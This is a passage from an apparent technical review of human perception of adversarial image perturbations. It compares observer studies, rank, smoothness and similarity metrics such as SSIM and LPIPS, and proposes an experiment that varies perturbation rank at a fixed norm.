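If a rank-one attacker changes both leafy quarters by 10 levels, either both smooth quarters must also change by 10 levels or one of them must change by more. An attacker with two modes can avoid this by confining one mode to each leafy quarter. A rank-one attacker could also avoid it by using only one leafy quarter, but would then have to fit the same norm into half the area.

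### What observers notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured the smallest change that people notice. They recruited 68 online workers and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Each participant viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat at 299×299 pixels and strengthened a perturbation step by step until the image looked just noticeably different. Participants could return to the original at any time. The ten perturbations for each photograph included PGD and FGSM attacks on an Inception V3 classifier.

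The ℓ2 norm alone did not determine visibility, because the threshold for a given photograph differed among the ten perturbations. On the macaw, the median participant noticed PGD at an ℓ2 norm of about 1,049 on the 0–255 scale, or 2.0 levels per value. When the perturbation lowered the image's contrast by moving every value towards mid-grey by the same amount, the median threshold was roughly four times as high, at about 4,402, or 8.5 levels per value.

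The contrast change probably has fewer strong singular modes than the PGD perturbation, because dark and bright pixels tend to form large connected areas. If so, the more concentrated perturbation was harder to see. But Sen and colleagues did not measure rank, and the two perturbations also differ in smoothness and in how they relate to the image.

A second pair of perturbations suggests the opposite. In the cat image, Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values, either at random positions or around the eyes. At any given strength, the two changes are equal in every pixel-based norm, including ℓ2. The median participant noticed the scattered dots at a strength of 62 levels and the change around the eyes at 37.

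Each perturbation's rank can be estimated from the positions of its pixels. Randomly scattered pixels mostly fall in different rows and columns, and 288 of them in a 299×299 channel give a rank of roughly 160. A square patch of about 288 pixels has only 17 rows, so its rank is at most 17. The lower-rank perturbation was easier to see here, but Sen and colleagues chose the eye region because people pay attention to it, so attention may explain the whole difference.

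Sen and colleagues also tested a cleaner pair of perturbations, each changing all three channels of 96 pixels. One changes an 8×12 block at the centre and has a rank of at most 8 per channel. The other changes scattered pixels and has a rank of around 75. The medians stated in the text are similar, at 35 levels for the block and 31 for the scattered pixels, but the block's median is for the cat photograph and the other is for the panda. All the behavioural data were released, so other researchers could compare the two perturbations on the same photograph.

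Several other results show how much visibility depends on details that rank leaves out:

- **Edges.** On the panda, the median participant noticed a change to a central 101×101 block at 6 levels, but a change to the whole image only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the border of the block gave it away.
- **Colour.** Also on the panda, people noticed 288 scattered red values at 57.5 levels, but the same number of values at 31 levels when these were all three channels of 96 pixels. This could matter for tensor attacks that repeat one pattern in every channel.
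- **Area.** Many participants never noticed a single red value that changed by 128 levels, the same change as in the last row of the table above. A pixel of a 32×32 image takes up far more of the picture, so people might notice it there.

Of the measures Sen and colleagues tested, the ℓ3 norm (the cube root of the sum of cubed absolute changes) varied least across the just-noticeable images. It gives large changes more weight than the ℓ2 norm does. For the patterns in the table, it rises from 0.13 for the uniform shift to 0.5 for the single value. It is still a rough guide to visibility, as the overlooked red pixel shows.

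On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the nuclear-norm attack at radius 5 had a mean ℓ2 norm of 5.80, or 3.8 levels per value. That is nearly twice the level at which the median participant noticed PGD on the macaw, yet the attack's radius is only half the one that Kazemi and colleagues consider invisible. Low-rank patterns may have a higher detection threshold than PGD, or careful observers may notice changes that the researchers did not.

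### Noticing a change and recognising the object

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether people could still name what an image showed. Their three online studies had 399 participants, each of whom saw only one kind of image. For the ℓ2 study, they attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of norm 6. This is 12 times the usual budget and changes each value by an average of 28 levels.

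They made two sets of attacked images with this norm, one starting from images with high structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals and the other from images with low SSIM. The table shows how often participants named the object correctly, along with results from a similar study that used an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1.

| Images | ℓ2 norm 6 | ℓ∞ norm 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 91% |
| Attacked, high SSIM | 89% | 79% |
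| Attacked, low SSIM | 57% | 36% |

At the same norm, then, the pattern determined whether people could recognise the object. Sharif and colleagues did not report the rank of either set, so we cannot tell from this result whether concentrated patterns do more or less damage. Recognition is also a much later stage than first noticing a change, since people may name a horse correctly while plainly seeing that something is wrong with the picture.

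In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants each picked the five images closest to an original from a set of up to 20. Their choices were consistent with one another but differed from the ranking by ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute pixel changes, so random opinions do not explain the disagreement between norms and people.

### Smooth perturbations

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, found that smoothness can make an attack visible. They restricted attacks on ImageNet classifiers to slow cosine waves, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. They described unrestricted attacks at this budget as imperceptible, but could see the smooth ones when they kept 128 or fewer of the 299 frequencies in each direction. They said the objects were still easy to recognise. They too judged visibility from example images, without a study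 of observers.

Keeping n frequencies in each direction also limits a channel's rank to n before clipping, so the visible attacks had lower rank as well as smoother patterns. Sharma and colleagues built another kind of attack that could separate the effects of rank and smoothness. It uses the same number of waves as a smooth attack with a rank limit of 128, but each wave must have one of the roughly 29 highest frequencies in at least one direction, which limits the rank to about 58. If low rank caused the visibility, this rapidly varying attack should be visible too, but they discuss the appearance of only the smooth attacks.

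Their finding seems to conflict with the macaw result, where people tolerated a large change across the whole image. One possible reason is that human vision is more sensitive to patterns of intermediate fineness than to very gradual or very fine ones. The comparisons also differ, because Sharma and colleagues fixed the ℓ∞ norm, and two attacks with the same ℓ∞ norm can have different ℓ2 norms.

Low rank may make an attack easier to see indirectly, by making it smoother. If the strongest modes are also the smoother ones, as in the *DUNE* attacks, an attacker who keeps only those modes at the original norm gets a smoother pattern. Sharma and colleagues found smooth attacks more effective than unrestricted ones against defended ImageNet models in most of their settings, so an attacker may have to accept some visibility to succeed.

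### Can similarity scores replace observers?

SSIM depends on local structure, so it can distinguish patterns that have equal singular values. The following scores use the usual constants and a small window with mean 127.5, for two rank-one perturbations that change every value by 2.3 levels. The textured window has a standard deviation of 30 levels, and its texture is uncorrelated with the checkerboard.

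| Perturbation | Flat grey window | Textured window |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Checkerboard | 0.92 | 0.997 |

The checkerboard lowers SSIM most in smooth regions, where no texture hides it. This agrees with the observation that people notice changes more easily there. SSIM is still an unreliable substitute for human observers. Sen and colleagues found that when different perturbations of the panda image were each just noticeable, their SSIM values clearly differed. In an example from Sharif and colleagues, two photographs of different animals score 0.89, while a photograph and a noisy copy of it score 0.77. A slightly rotated and shifted picture of a horse scores only 0.36 against the original.

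Haghjooei and Rezghi rely on SSIM to argue that rank-one attacks are harder to see. TenAd's perturbations have rank one, while those of VBAD, an unrestricted video attack, have ranks of 100 to 106 along the rows and columns. TenAd's SSIM was about 0.4 and VBAD's was almost zero. The VBAD figure is implausible because the SSIM formula gives about 0.8 for a change of 3.6 levels at every pixel in a flat grey window, and more in a textured one. The two attacks also differ in norm, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of rank even if the SSIM figures were correct.

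LPIPS measures how different two images are by comparing the activations they produce in a neural network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes it as scaling the activations at each position to length 1, then comparing them between the two images with weights learned from human judgements. The paper uses LPIPS instead of a pixel norm to limit how visible an attack may be.

Adversarial perturbations are a difficult case for any such measure because attackers design them to disturb neural network activations. Sen and colleagues measured how far just-noticeable changes to a macaw image moved it in the last hidden layer of Inception V3. The median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD. This distance is not LPIPS, and the gap may be smaller for other networks because the attack targeted Inception V3 itself.

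LPIPS can also misjudge how similar two images look to people. *E-LPIPS* (2019) constructs images that LPIPS rates as close to an original but that people see as different, and tiny changes that LPIPS rates as large. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations often reverse which of two images a metric rates as closer to a reference.

A measure that compares only the singular values of two images would be worse still. Turning a photograph upside down leaves every singular value unchanged because it only reorders the pixels by reversing rows or columns, so the measure would rate the two pictures as identical. Jere and colleagues suggest using the SVD differently, and argue that image rank could be a better guide to human perception than pixel norms. They point out that images with uniform noise or a solid patch can be the same ℓ2 distance from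 the original and look very different. Truncating an image to lower and lower rank, by contrast, produces a single series of pictures that people find gradually harder to recognise.

That series covers only the distortion from removing an image's weak modes and gives no score for an arbitrary pattern that an attacker adds. It also shows that a change spread over many modes can be hard to see. Truncating a 224×224 photograph to 100 modes typically subtracts the other 124, and people can barely see this rank-124 change. However, those modes are weak, so the example does not compare low-rank and high-rank changes of equal norm.

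### An experiment that varies only rank

None of the studies with observers deliberately varies rank while holding the norm fixed. A simple way to do this is to add r patterns of equal strength, each the product of a row cosine wave and a column cosine wave, with no two patterns sharing a row frequency or a column frequency. The sum has rank r and r equal singular values.

For a 224×224 photograph, a researcher could draw all the frequencies from a narrow band, such as 20 to 40 half-cycles across the image. Patterns of rank 1, 3, 10 and 20 would then be similarly fine, cover the whole picture and have the same ℓ2 norm. The largest pixel change would still differ, from about twice the root-mean-square change at rank 1 to roughly four times at rank 20. The researcher would have to report this difference, and could also test a set of patterns with the same largest pixel change.

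Observers would see the original and the altered photograph in random order and say which one was altered. Guessing gives 50% correct answers, so the norm at which observers reach 75% is a reasonable threshold. Participants in Sen and colleagues' study decided for themselves what counted as noticeable, a weakness this design avoids. A second version without the original would better match the situation of someone inspecting uploaded images. With 42 participants, Sen and colleagues could detect a difference as large as 62 versus 37 levels, but detecting a small effect of rank would require more people or more trials.

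The same observers could then judge real attacks. The researcher would run PGD and LoRa-PGD at several ranks on full-size photographs, clip and round the results, and match the ℓ2 norms of the remaining perturbations. Measuring the frequencies in each perturbation would show whether smoothness explains any difference in visibility. A separate series with equal nuclear norms would show how visible the low-rank attacks are when their ℓ2 norms are larger.

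An attacker cares about the share of images that fool the model at a given level of visibility. On defended networks, LoRa-PGD changes fewer predictions than PGD at the same ℓ2 norm, so it needs a somewhat larger norm to match PGD's success rate. Even if observers found the two attacks equally visible at equal norm, LoRa-PGD would be easier to see at equal success rates.
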